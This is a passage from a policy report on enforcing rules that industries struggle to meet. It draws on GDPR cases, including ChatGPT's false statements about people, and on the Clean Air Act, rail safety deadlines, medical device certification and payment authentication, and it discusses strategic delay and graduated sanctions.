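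By then the DPC had fined Meta €1.2 billion, still the largest GDPR fine. In its May 2023 decision, the DPC found that Meta's contracts and extra safeguards did not make up for the gaps in US law, according to DLA Piper. It gave Meta five months to suspend further transfers. The DPC had proposed a suspension without a fine, but the EDPB overruled it. Thousands of other companies had relied on the same contracts, so this was selective enforcement, though Meta was among those that transferred the most data.

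Meta never had to stop its transfers, because the Commission approved a replacement for Privacy Shield in July 2023, three months before Meta's deadline. The approval relied on an order President Biden had signed in October 2022, which limited surveillance and created a new way for Europeans to complain about it. Companies that joined the new arrangement could transfer data lawfully again.

The fine came seven months after the American concessions, so it cannot have produced them. The threat of a suspension may have helped bring them about, since Meta had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. Governments eventually removed the obstacle, after three years in which most companies had kept transferring data.

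noyb regards the fine as a sign of failed enforcement, since the DPC took more than ten years to reach its first decision in the case. In April 2026 the fine was still under appeal.

The DPC later took a similar approach to TikTok's data transfers to China. In April 2025 it fined the company €530 million and gave it six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

### Advertising auctions

When someone opens a web page, the site often auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second, a process called real-time bidding. The site sends potential advertisers a description of the visitor, which may include a device identifier, a rough location and the subject of the page. Hundreds of companies can receive it, so the visitor cannot realistically know who they all are. The site also has no control over what they do with the data.

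In June 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported that the online advertising industry was processing sensitive data unlawfully because companies were not obtaining the explicit consent they needed. For example, an auction for advertising space on a page about a disease might reveal something about the visitor's health. The ICO gave the industry six months to change.

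In January 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office welcomed promises of reform from Google and the British branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association. It paused its investigation into online advertising auctions that May because of the pandemic and resumed it in January 2021. It does not appear to have fined any company over the auctions themselves. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Google's advertising exchange in May 2019, but the commission's April 2026 list contains no fine on Google.

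Belgium took a different approach and acted against the industry's consent system. IAB Europe, which is based in Brussels, sets the rules for many of the pop-ups that ask visitors to agree to personalised advertising. The system stores each visitor's choices in a short code and passes that code to the companies in the auction. In February 2022 the Belgian authority found that the system broke the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan to fix the problems.

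IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the code can be personal data and that IAB Europe shares responsibility for how the system records people's choices, but is not automatically responsible for what advertisers do with the data afterwards. In May 2025 the Belgian court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds, but reached much the same conclusions about the consent system itself and confirmed the fine.

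The case lasted about six years from the first complaints, and the €250,000 fine was trivial for the advertising industry. But by ruling against the body that writes the industry's rules, the authority could affect thousands of companies at once instead of pursuing each one separately. In 2023, while the case was under way, IAB Europe stopped letting companies use "legitimate interests" instead of consent to justify personalised advertising. That improved the consent pop-ups, but the ad auctions continued, and companies still had no good way to control the data after sending it out.

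### Cookie banners in France

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to track people for advertising. The duty to ask permission comes from the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications, while the GDPR sets the standard for valid consent. The GDPR's rule that one authority leads each cross-border case does not apply to ePrivacy breaches, so France's data protection authority, the CNIL, could fine Google without waiting for its Irish counterpart.

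In July 2019 the CNIL announced that continuing to browse a site would no longer count as consent, but it gave companies time to adapt. Privacy groups challenged this grace period, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld it in October 2019. A European authority can therefore sometimes lawfully tolerate a widespread breach for a limited time.

The CNIL published its final guidance in October 2020, which required refusing cookies to be as easy as accepting them. Companies had until the end of March 2021 to comply. In May 2021 the CNIL sent formal notices to about 20 organisations that still made refusal harder, and by the end of the year it had sent about 90.

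On 31 December 2021, the French data protection authority (CNIL) fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It gave both companies three months to fix this, after which each would face a penalty of €100,000 per day. In April 2022, Google announced a "Reject all" button for its search engine and YouTube across Europe.

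In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% of 680 popular British websites using the most common consent tools met minimum requirements based on EU law. Their study gives an idea of compliance before the campaign, though it did not cover France. The CNIL measured the effect on popular French sites between January 2021 and August 2022. The share that placed more than six third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site itself, fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that placed none rose from 20% to 29%.

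These figures do not prove that the CNIL's campaign caused the change. Browsers were blocking more third-party cookies in the same period, and a site with only two such cookies can still break the law. But the timing is consistent with the campaign having an effect, and Google changed its banner soon after the fine. The breach was also unusually easy to fix, because any web developer can add a button, and the CNIL could check compliance by visiting a site.

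The CNIL has continued to fine companies over cookies. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million, partly over advertisements in Gmail, and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. Those two fines made up nearly all of the total France imposed that year and about 41% of the total in the EDPB's table. Much of what commentators call GDPR enforcement in 2025 therefore consisted of fines under other rules. DLA Piper warns that its French figures also combine these with GDPR fines.

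### Language models and the right to correct or erase data

Companies have no simple way to make a language model accurate about people. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to have their data corrected or erased. A company can do this in a database by changing or deleting an entry. But a language model stores what it learned across billions of numerical parameters, and it can generate false statements about people that appeared nowhere in its training data. Developers can filter the output, but a filter may leave the information in the model and can fail when a question is reworded. Retraining a large model after every request would be extremely expensive and would not guarantee accurate answers.

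The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce stated in a preliminary report in May 2024 that companies cannot use technical impossibility to justify a breach. It also said that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. In December 2024 the EDPB advised that authorities must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, and that they can order a developer to delete a model it trained unlawfully. In 2025 the EDPB extended the taskforce's work to generative AI generally.

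These statements are strict, but they do not specify how accurate a model has to be. This matters because the errors people complain about differ in seriousness. In April 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, only block information about him. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. One could reasonably tolerate an occasional wrong date of birth from a general-purpose chatbot, but hardly a false claim that someone murdered his children.

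Italy was the first EU country to act against ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, the lawyer Wery (2023) criticised the decision as rushed and poorly reasoned. The Garante then set conditions for lifting the ban, including that OpenAI let people correct false information about them or, if correction was technically impossible, have it erased. OpenAI said it could not make corrections and offered a way to request erasure. ChatGPT returned four weeks after the ban began.

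This was a form of conditional relief. The Garante accepted a substitute for a correction that OpenAI could not make, and it also obtained clearer information for users and an age check. It had acted against a single company that could make the changes quickly, and users in Italy still had access to other chatbots.

The Garante completed its investigation in late 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. It announced that the fine was for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, telling users too little, failing to report a data breach and lacking proper age checks. It did not cite the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to press reports.

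In July 2026 the Garante fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists the reasons: inadequate information for users, late paperwork, late appointment of an EU representative, and weak protection for minors. Again, none concerned accuracy or erasure, where compliance is harder to judge than whether paperwork was late.

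## Do firms delay on purpose, and do hard deadlines force solutions?

OpenAI has claimed that it could not correct false statements about people. Regulators often have to judge such claims without knowing how hard the company has tried. Some firms cannot comply, but others may be holding back effort because they expect relief if enough firms fail together, a practice known as strategic delay.

### When waiting pays

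Suppose that complying with a rule costs a firm 60 and the fine for ignoring it is 100. If the firm waits, it pays nothing if relief comes and 100 if it does not. If p is the probability of relief, the expected cost of waiting is:

100 × (1 − p)

The firm gains by waiting if it thinks the chance of relief is more than 40%, because the expected cost of waiting is then less than the 60 it would spend to comply. At 50%, for example, waiting costs 50 on average. A fine of 300 would raise the threshold to 80%.

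The example assumes that relief permanently spares the firm the compliance cost of 60. A postponement only delays that cost, and at 5% interest a year's delay saves about 3. If the postponement does not come, the firm pays the fine and still has to comply. Risking 100 to save 3 makes sense only if the firm is about 97% sure of relief. A firm therefore has little reason to gamble on a single one-year postponement. It has much more reason if it expects repeated postponements, or expects the legislature to weaken the rule eventually.

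The chance of relief also rises when other firms fail to comply. Suppose the firm puts that chance at 10% if its rivals comply and 70% if they do not. Complying costs 60, while waiting has an expected cost of 90 if its rivals comply and 30 if they do not. The firm therefore saves money by waiting if it expects its rivals to wait too, so a whole industry can end up waiting without any agreement.

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applies game theory to car makers and their regulator. In the model, the firms know more than the regulator about what they could achieve, and the regulator has to infer from their results whether a standard is possible. The firms therefore gain by under-investing in research, because their poor results lead the regulator to believe that the standard is impossible and to relax it.

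Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator sees a 50% chance that a standard is impossible to meet. If the standard is achievable, serious research finds a solution 80% of the time and token research 20%. The regulator should then raise its estimate that the standard is impossible to 83% if serious research fails, but only to 56% if token research fails. Firms therefore do best if they make a token effort and the regulator mistakes it for a serious one.

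The model explains why car makers might have done too little research, but it is not evidence that they did.

### The car makers and the Clean Air Act

American regulators had reasons to suspect the car makers of delaying on purpose. In the 1960s California approved exhaust devices from independent developers, which meant new cars had to meet the state's standard by 1966. The car makers then announced engine changes that made those devices unnecessary, and the developers left the field, according to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest car makers for conspiring to delay emission controls, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

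That suit ended in a settlement that barred the companies from sharing research on emissions. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this created an "information vacuum". The settlement made it harder for the companies to coordinate a delay, but also harder for anyone to find out what the industry as a whole could do.

In December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 90% cuts in cars' carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions, starting with 1975 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. This was a technology-forcing rule, since no car on sale could meet it. The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year only. A carmaker applying for a suspension had to show that the technology was unavailable, and the EPA had to find that the carmaker had made "all good faith efforts" and that a suspension was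 essential to the public interest.

Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused all of them in May. The EPA had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which cars had to keep meeting them. Ruckelshaus adjusted the test results for factors such as fuel quality and wear, and concluded that the companies would probably meet the limits in time.

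In February 1973 the appeals court sent the refusal back to the EPA. It accepted that the agency could base its decision on likely progress, but wanted better evidence that the prediction was reliable. It also reasoned that an unnecessary suspension would do modest harm to air quality, while a wrong refusal could disrupt an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. The EPA could in theory shut the industry down, but the court thought this power would "undoubtedly never be exercised".

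The court also noted that Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. But if any of the three big companies failed to meet the limits, the EPA would probably relax them to whatever the slowest could manage. Because emission controls made cars perform worse, Ford would then have paid for better controls and have cars that were less pleasant to drive than its competitors'. Leading firms therefore have a reason to slow down when regulators set relief at the level of the slowest firm.

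### A suspension with conditions

Ruckelshaus decided again on 11 April 1973, after new hearings. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his reasoning. By then, six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits. His staff estimated that 93% of General Motors' sales were almost certain to pass, compared with 55% for Ford, 26% for two smaller companies and none for Chrysler. The figure for the whole industry was 66%. General Motors was now well ahead of Ford, which the court had treated as the leader only two months earlier. This suggests that outsiders found it hard to judge the companies' progress.

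Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension mainly because he feared production failures if the companies fitted catalytic converters to some ten million cars at once. These devices burn off pollutants in the exhaust, and nobody had mass-produced the type required. He would have discounted a warning of such failures from the car makers alone, but two suppliers of catalysts and their components gave the same warning, although they stood to lose sales from a delay.

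He also set interim limits. California's were strict enough to require converters on all new passenger cars sold in the state, which had about a tenth of the market.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 national limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limit, national | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

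Even with the suspension, the companies had to cut emissions to about half the 1974 limits, and each had to learn to make converters on a small scale before fitting them everywhere.

Converters arrived on 1975 models, but the original limits were postponed again. By 1977 Congress had moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and had loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. The industry's predictions of ruin did not come true, and a report for the California Air Resources Board found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total sales of new cars. The law produced a technology that the companies had called unavailable, but the full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide came five or six years later than Congress had demanded.

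### Honda's engine

While the American companies argued they could not meet the limits, Honda had already done so without a catalytic converter. It had redesigned the combustion chamber in its CVCC engine to burn fuel more cleanly. Every Honda car the EPA tested met the 1975 limits "with ease", and Honda reported the same for a small Chevrolet it had converted. Another Japanese company, Toyo Kogyo, met the limits with a rotary engine, though that engine used at least 15% more fuel than a conventional one.

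Honda's results showed that the limits were technically achievable, but the American companies could still argue that they couldn't meet them by 1975. Honda had only just begun testing its system on a full-sized American car, and Ruckelshaus accepted that other manufacturers would need well over five years to re-equip their factories. He added that if they had begun work on such engines early in 1971, large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits. But he conceded that this was hindsight, and did not conclude that the companies had acted in bad faith. By starting late, an industry can thus make itself unable to comply by the time the regulator has to decide.

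### Who could move the deadline

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the emission limits with another technology-forcing rule for the same companies. The Department of Transportation wanted cars to protect people in the front seats automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. The industry had introduced an airbag system by then, but the rule went through years of changes and fell short of its goals.

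In earlier work from 2002, Gerard and Lave attributed the difference to credibility. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, but the EPA needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadline, so car makers had less to gain by lobbying the EPA. On the figures above, a company that put its chance of relief at 50% from the safety agency and 30% from the EPA would wait under the safety agency's deadline but comply with the EPA's.

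Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the technology as a "black box". Although an airbag system had been introduced, airbags were not necessarily as close to ready as catalytic converters, particularly since car makers had to develop them with suppliers. Two cases are too few to settle whether the rules or the technology mattered more. Congress could also be persuaded to grant delays in the emissions case, so taking that power away from an agency makes relief harder to get but does not rule it out.

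### Automatic braking on American railways

In September 2008 a commuter train driver in Los Angeles who was texting missed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress ordered railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015. The system automatically slows or stops a train if the driver makes a dangerous mistake. An earlier bill would have let the government grant two-year extensions, but Congress left that power out of the final law.

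The strict deadline did not produce compliance. By 2013 most railways were already reporting that they would miss it, according to *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Two years later, 20 of the 29 railways interviewed for GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) expected to finish one to five years late.

The railways had some good reasons for the delay. The system has more than 20 major components, many of them new, and only a few suppliers made them. Railways needed radio frequencies that the owners sometimes refused to sell. Each system also had to work with the trains of other companies using the same track, and one large freight railway had 260 such companies. Commuter railways also lacked money.

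The Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) shows that progress nevertheless varied widely. The Los Angeles commuter railway, which had suffered the 2008 crash, had fully equipped all 109 of its locomotives and other control vehicles, while Boston's had equipped none of its 310. Among the big freight companies, BNSF had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives. Union Pacific had fully equipped none of its 6,532, although it had fitted radios to 1,855. The regulator complained that some railways had not stepped up their efforts even under threat of penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day.

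Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC* (2015) reported that the railways had made a threat of their own, warning Congress that they would probably have to stop traffic on major routes if it did not move the deadline. In October 2015 Congress moved it to the end of 2018. A railway could get up to two more years, but only if by then it had installed all the equipment, acquired its radio frequencies, trained the relevant staff, made specified progress in testing and committed to a final date.

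According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*, the freight railways had completed 20% of their track segments by the third quarter of 2016 and 94% two years later. Passenger railways went from 13% to 77%. Only four of the 41 railways had finished by the end of 2018, but positive train control was running on 71% of the required route miles. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that it was running on all 57,536 required miles by 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline. The government had contributed about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

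The milestones probably helped, because a railway that had bought no equipment by 2018 could not qualify for more time. But the change of pace was smaller than the figures suggest. Railways had spent years developing components and mapping track before they could complete any segment, so completions would have come late even with steady work. The delay also did harm. In May 2015 a speeding train crashed in Philadelphia, on track where the system was not yet running, and killed eight people. Accident investigators said the system would have prevented the crash.

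### Medical devices and the queue for certificates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required manufacturers to get new certificates for many products already on sale. The independent inspection bodies that issue these certificates first had to be approved themselves. The EU delayed the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic, but products with old certificates could generally stay on the market until May 2024.

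According to Cabonce (2023), the inspection bodies had received just over 8,000 applications by October 2022, while 22,793 old certificates were due to expire in 2024. Only 36 inspection bodies had approval by early 2023. Fearing shortages, the EU extended the deadline in March 2023 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the product's risk. The extension was conditional, and BSI's *(EU) 2023/607*, a notice from one of the inspection bodies, told manufacturers that by 26 May 2024 they needed a quality management system that met the new rules and a formal application.

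The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the EU commissioned, makes it possible to check whether manufacturers used the extra time. Its surveys give these approximate rates:

| Period | New applications per month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2022 | 320 |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | 540 |
| March to June 2023 | 790 |
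| June to October 2023 | 1,170 |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | 640 |
| February to June 2024 | 1,390 |
| June to October 2024 | 510 |

Applications were already rising before March 2023 and kept rising afterwards, so manufacturers do not seem to have treated the extension as permission to stop. But many waited until the end to apply. More than a fifth of all the applications received by June 2024 came in the last four months. A more frequent count in the same survey shows 2,944 applications in May and June 2024, and only 818 in the following two months.

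These counts include failed applications and changes to existing certificates, so they do not show how many old products were still waiting. But they suggest that the application deadline influenced manufacturers more than the distant deadline for holding a certificate. The railways' 2018 milestones worked similarly. In both cases, firms could largely complete the steps required by the interim deadline themselves, while the final result depended partly on suppliers, other railways or inspectors.

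### Telling inability from delay

Spending is one sign of whether a company is trying to comply. Chrysler spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors in each of the three years after the 1970 law, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. It also chose a catalyst supplier whose product it had never tested in a vehicle over one with the best test record, to save about $5 a car. But low spending may not mean that a company is delaying on purpose. American Motors spent about as much as Chrysler relative to its market share, and Ruckelshaus thought small car makers might be less able to fund research.

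A competitor's compliance, such as Honda's, is also evidence that other firms could comply, provided that the competitor faces a similar task. The wide variation in AI developers' safeguards is useful evidence of this kind. But the Los Angeles railway, for example, was a poor comparison for Union Pacific because it was far smaller. If nobody complies, the regulator learns less than it might think, because in Yao's model the firms want it to see them all fail.

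A regulator can also watch what happens after it grants relief. If progress stops after each extension and resumes only as the next deadline approaches, firms are probably waiting for the deadline. They may not be delaying strategically, since a firm can leave work late just to avoid paying for it early, as many clients did with the codes they needed under MiFID II. Steady progress after an extension does not rule out earlier delay, because the industry may have done too little before the extension.

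The shortage of inspectors explains only part of the delay in certifying medical devices. Inspectors' records show that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the certification time on average and inspection bodies for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Incomplete applications caused 39% of refusals.

These three histories don't show whether the industry as a whole delayed on purpose. For medical devices, Taylor Wessing's *Placing medical devices on UK and EU markets* (2023) suggested that the low number of applications could reflect delay, decisions to stop selling in the EU, or both. Withdrawals were common. More than half of the EU's device companies have since cut their product ranges, according to a study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The railways' uneven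 progress suggests that some could have done more, but not that they were counting on relief.

The EPA had far better evidence about Chrysler. It obtained six volumes of internal documents and held two extra days of hearings. Ruckelshaus still could not establish bad faith. He admitted that the consequences had influenced him, because a finding against Chrysler could have closed the company in 1975 and put its employees out of work. He concluded "with serious reservations" that Chrysler had met the good-faith requirement, and the company got the same extra year as everyone else.

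## Does graduated or selective enforcement reduce harm?

Ruckelshaus had to judge in a single decision whether Chrysler was unable or unwilling to comply. A regulator with a range of sanctions can instead start with a mild one and see how the firm responds. Ayres and Braithwaite developed the best-known model of this approach, the enforcement pyramid, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

### The enforcement pyramid

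Persuasion is the base of the pyramid, and regulators should use it most. If a firm does not improve, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes. The last steps, at the top, are to suspend the firm's licence and then revoke it. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives several reasons for trying persuasion before punishment. Punishment is expensive, and an inspectorate that relies on it will spend more time in court than in mines. It can also turn firms that wanted to obey into opponents. Regulators have to rely more on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors take inspectors aside, point out a hazard that head office would not pay to fix,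 and ask them to insist on the fix.

Persuasion works on reluctant firms only if they expect something worse to follow. A single drastic power is not enough, because the regulator will hardly ever use it. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a station off the air, for example, stations can ignore its requests. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want many steps of increasing severity, so that the regulator always has a next one it could plausibly take. Firms also gain less by stalling under this approach, because penalties and inspections increase while they wait.

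The evidence that regulators do better with severe sanctions in reserve is weaker than the theory. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers, such as closing down a broadcaster or stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". The study could not measure whether the agencies achieved their goals. An agency may leave its powers unused because firms comply, or because it is too close to those firms.

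### What can replace the top of the pyramid

The enforcement pyramid depends on the regulator being able to remove a stubborn firm without stopping the market from working. That threat is not believable when every firm is in breach, and the lower steps then lose force too, because a warning only works if firms expect tougher action to follow. Escalation also takes staff, since each firm needs its own inspections and hearings. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes a government department that used its staff and resources too inflexibly to adjust its inspections even in ordinary times.

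Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the government makes each firm write its own rules, then approves and enforces them. If that also fails, the government imposes detailed rules, with punishment that is discretionary at first and then automatic. The prospect of stricter rules gives trade associations a reason to discipline their slowest members. But the threat is weak against an industry that cannot comply, because a stricter rule is no easier to meet and legislatures have often given industries more time when all their firms failed together.

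Regulators can more believably threaten to restrict part of what a product does. For example, an authority could let employers use a CV-sorting tool to rank applications but forbid them to reject anyone automatically. In the earlier example, ten firms each provide a service worth €1 billion and do €100 million of harm. If 5% of the service's value comes from uses that cause 80% of the harm, banning those uses at all ten firms would cost customers €500 million and prevent €800 million of harm, while closing the firms would cost €10 billion and prevent €1 billion. Firms have reason to believe the threat of a partial ban because the regulator has good reason to carry it out.

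Similarly, the authority could cap deployment by limiting how many customers a provider serves, or how many decisions its system makes, until the system passes specified tests. Harm then stops growing while engineers work on the problem. The cap puts the most pressure on expanding firms and hardly any on firms with flat sales.

Penalties can also rise with time. Suppose an authority charges a firm €10,000 a day and doubles the rate every 90 days. The firm pays €0.9 million in the first 90 days, €1.8 million in the next 90 and €3.6 million in the 90 after that. If non-compliance saves it €2 million every 90 days, it will wait 180 days and then comply, without the authority having to threaten closure. But if no firm knows how to comply, the penalty becomes a growing tax, and firms that cannot pay it will leave the market anyway. Limits on uses still protect people even then.

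### Harrington's puzzle

In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington observed that American plants seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely inspected most of them and seldom fined the violators they caught. A plant that only compared the cost of compliance with the expected fine would have polluted.

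Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat plants differently according to their record. Suppose compliance costs a plant €2,000 a year and the largest fine is €1,500. Even a yearly inspection would not make compliance worthwhile. Now suppose the regulator inspects plants with a good record only once in ten years, on average, and does not fine them for a first breach. It puts plants it catches in breach on a watch list, where it inspects them every year and fines every breach. A plant gets off the list after ten years without a breach.

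A plant on the list can either pay a €1,500 fine every year indefinitely, or comply for ten years and then pollute at no cost for about another ten, until an inspector catches it again. Over those 20 years, the fines would total €30,000 and compliance would cost €20,000, so the plant complies while it is on the list. The regulator therefore secures compliance half the time, even though the annual fine is smaller than the annual cost of complying.

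The watch list can explain why plants comply half the time, but not why they comply most of the time. Managers may also obey the law for its own sake or overestimate the risk of a fine. Plants often report their own emissions, and some may underreport them, so compliance may be lower than it appears.

The watch list works because most plants are not on it. If every plant is in breach, the regulator must put them all on the list and inspect them every year, which is the expense it wanted to avoid. It could instead start with the worst few and add others as those improve.

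### What escalation gains

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much graduated enforcement achieves under the US Clean Air Act. The EPA designates repeat offenders as "high priority violators", inspects them more closely and fines them more heavily. The data covered 107,705 plants, according to a summary by the researcher Figueiredo.

The economists modelled how each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, given the fines and scrutiny it expects. They estimated the costs that would explain the plants' actual behaviour, then simulated a regulator that ignored a plant's history. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would be 164% higher than under escalation. To keep pollution at the same level, the regulator would have to raise fines by 519%.

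A simplified example shows where such a gain can come from. Suppose a plant with old equipment breaks the rules every year, while one with new equipment does so by accident one year in five. New equipment costs €100,000 and lasts five years. A uniform fine of €25,000 is just enough to make a plant invest, because investing reduces expected fines over five years from €125,000 to €25,000, but plants that invest can still expect to pay that €25,000 for accidents.

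Now suppose that the regulator fines a plant €30,000 for breaking the rules, but only if it also broke them the year before. Over five years, a plant with old equipment pays €120,000, while one with new equipment pays about €4,800 on average, because accidents seldom put it in breach two years in a row. The incentive to invest is stronger than under the earlier scheme, and plants with new equipment pay about a fifth of what they paid then.

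The 164% and 519% figures come from simulations, so they depend on how well the model describes plants' decisions. The plants could buy equipment that reduced their emissions. If no such equipment existed, a high-priority plant could not get off the list, and escalation would lose most of its value.

### Strong authentication for online payments

The EU's rule on strong customer authentication for card payments shows how graduated enforcement can work when nearly a whole industry is unready. The rule makes people prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. It was due to apply from 14 September 2019, but many banks and online shops were not ready.

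In June 2019 the EBA allowed national authorities to hold back enforcement for payment firms that agreed a migration plan with them. In October it set a common end date of 31 December 2020 and required firms to report their progress. This was conditional relief from a rule that stayed in force. EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) gives these figures from card issuers:

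| | June 2020 | Sept. 2020 | Dec. 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards ready for strong authentication (median country) | 62% | 64% | 91% | 98% |
| Payments that broke the rule (median country) | 73% | 63% | 60% | 11% |
| Fraud as a share of payment value (average) | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The share of cards ready for the new checks rose from 62% to 91% in the second half of 2020, so banks clearly prepared during the relief. But most payments still broke the rule in December, and that share fell sharply only after the relief ended. Firms seem to have built the systems because of the plans and put them to use because of the deadline.

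Much of the new compliance also came from exemptions. The rule lets banks skip the extra check for some payments, such as small or low-risk ones. Between the last quarter of 2020 and April 2021, the average share of payments that issuers exempted rose from 12% to 35%. An authority that only counts compliant payments could therefore overestimate how many people go through the extra check.

France used a mild sanction that it could apply to everyone, described in the *Annual Report 2020* (2021) of OSMP, a payment security body chaired by the central bank. From October 2020, banks refused non-compliant payments above €2,000, but the shop could immediately resubmit the payment with the proper check. The threshold fell to €1,000 in January 2021, then to €500, €250 and €100, and reached zero on 15 May. Refusing one payment is much easier than closing a shop, and each reduction affected only part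 of the remaining trade. By the end of June, about 95% of French shops' online card payments, by value, complied.

France's last step came four and a half months after the common deadline. Banks also spared hotels, transport and events, which the pandemic had hit hard. Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2021* says that some authorities in other countries also considered introducing the rule in stages in early 2021.

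The delay helped, because full enforcement on the original date would probably have blocked many genuine purchases. In September 2020, strong authentication in France failed over ten percentage points more often than the old text-message codes. The gap later narrowed to about three points.

### How much fraud the rule prevented

Fraud reported by card issuers fell by half between June 2020 and April 2021, but half of that drop had occurred by December, when most payments still broke the rule. The EBA says only that the rule may have caused the drop. It adds that the figures slightly understate fraud because firms discover some of it later.

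Payments to shops outside Europe are a rough comparison, because the rule does not apply there. The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* covers cards issued in the Single Euro Payments Area, which includes the EU and some of its neighbours. In 2021, fraud on cross-border payments within the area fell by 16% while the payments grew by 25.5%, so fraud per euro spent fell by about a third. On payments to places outside it, fraud rose by 6% and spending by 21.6%, so fraud per euro spent fell by about 13%.

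The difference of 20 percentage points suggests that the rule helped, but it does not isolate the rule's effect. The figures include payments in shops, and the pandemic disrupted travel in both years. Fraud outside the area had fallen by around 30% in 2020, so part of the 2021 rise may have been a return to normal.

Fraud on online and other remote card payments fell by 12.1% in 2021 to €1.28 billion, a drop of about €180 million. If the rule caused the entire drop and would have done the same a year earlier, delaying enforcement by a year allowed about that much extra fraud. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be lower because part of the drop had other causes.

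The benefit seems to have lasted. In 2024 card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, according to EBA (2025), though such payments may be riskier for other reasons. But criminals have adapted by targeting exempt payments or tricking people into approving fraudulent ones. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024.

France responded by extending its limits to other risky payments. OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) puts the fraud rate on internet card payments at 0.124% in 2025, half the 2020 level. France's limit on card payments by phone or post had a more mixed effect. The value of these payments fell by 21% but fraud on them fell by only 7%, so the fraud rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322%. A cap can reduce total harm while making the remaining activity look more dangerous, so regulators should measure both total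 harm and the rate of harm.

### Choosing whom to pursue

A regulator that cannot pursue every offender can start with those that do the most harm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested random inspections instead with an environmental regulator in India. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random within that group, but compliance rose only slightly.

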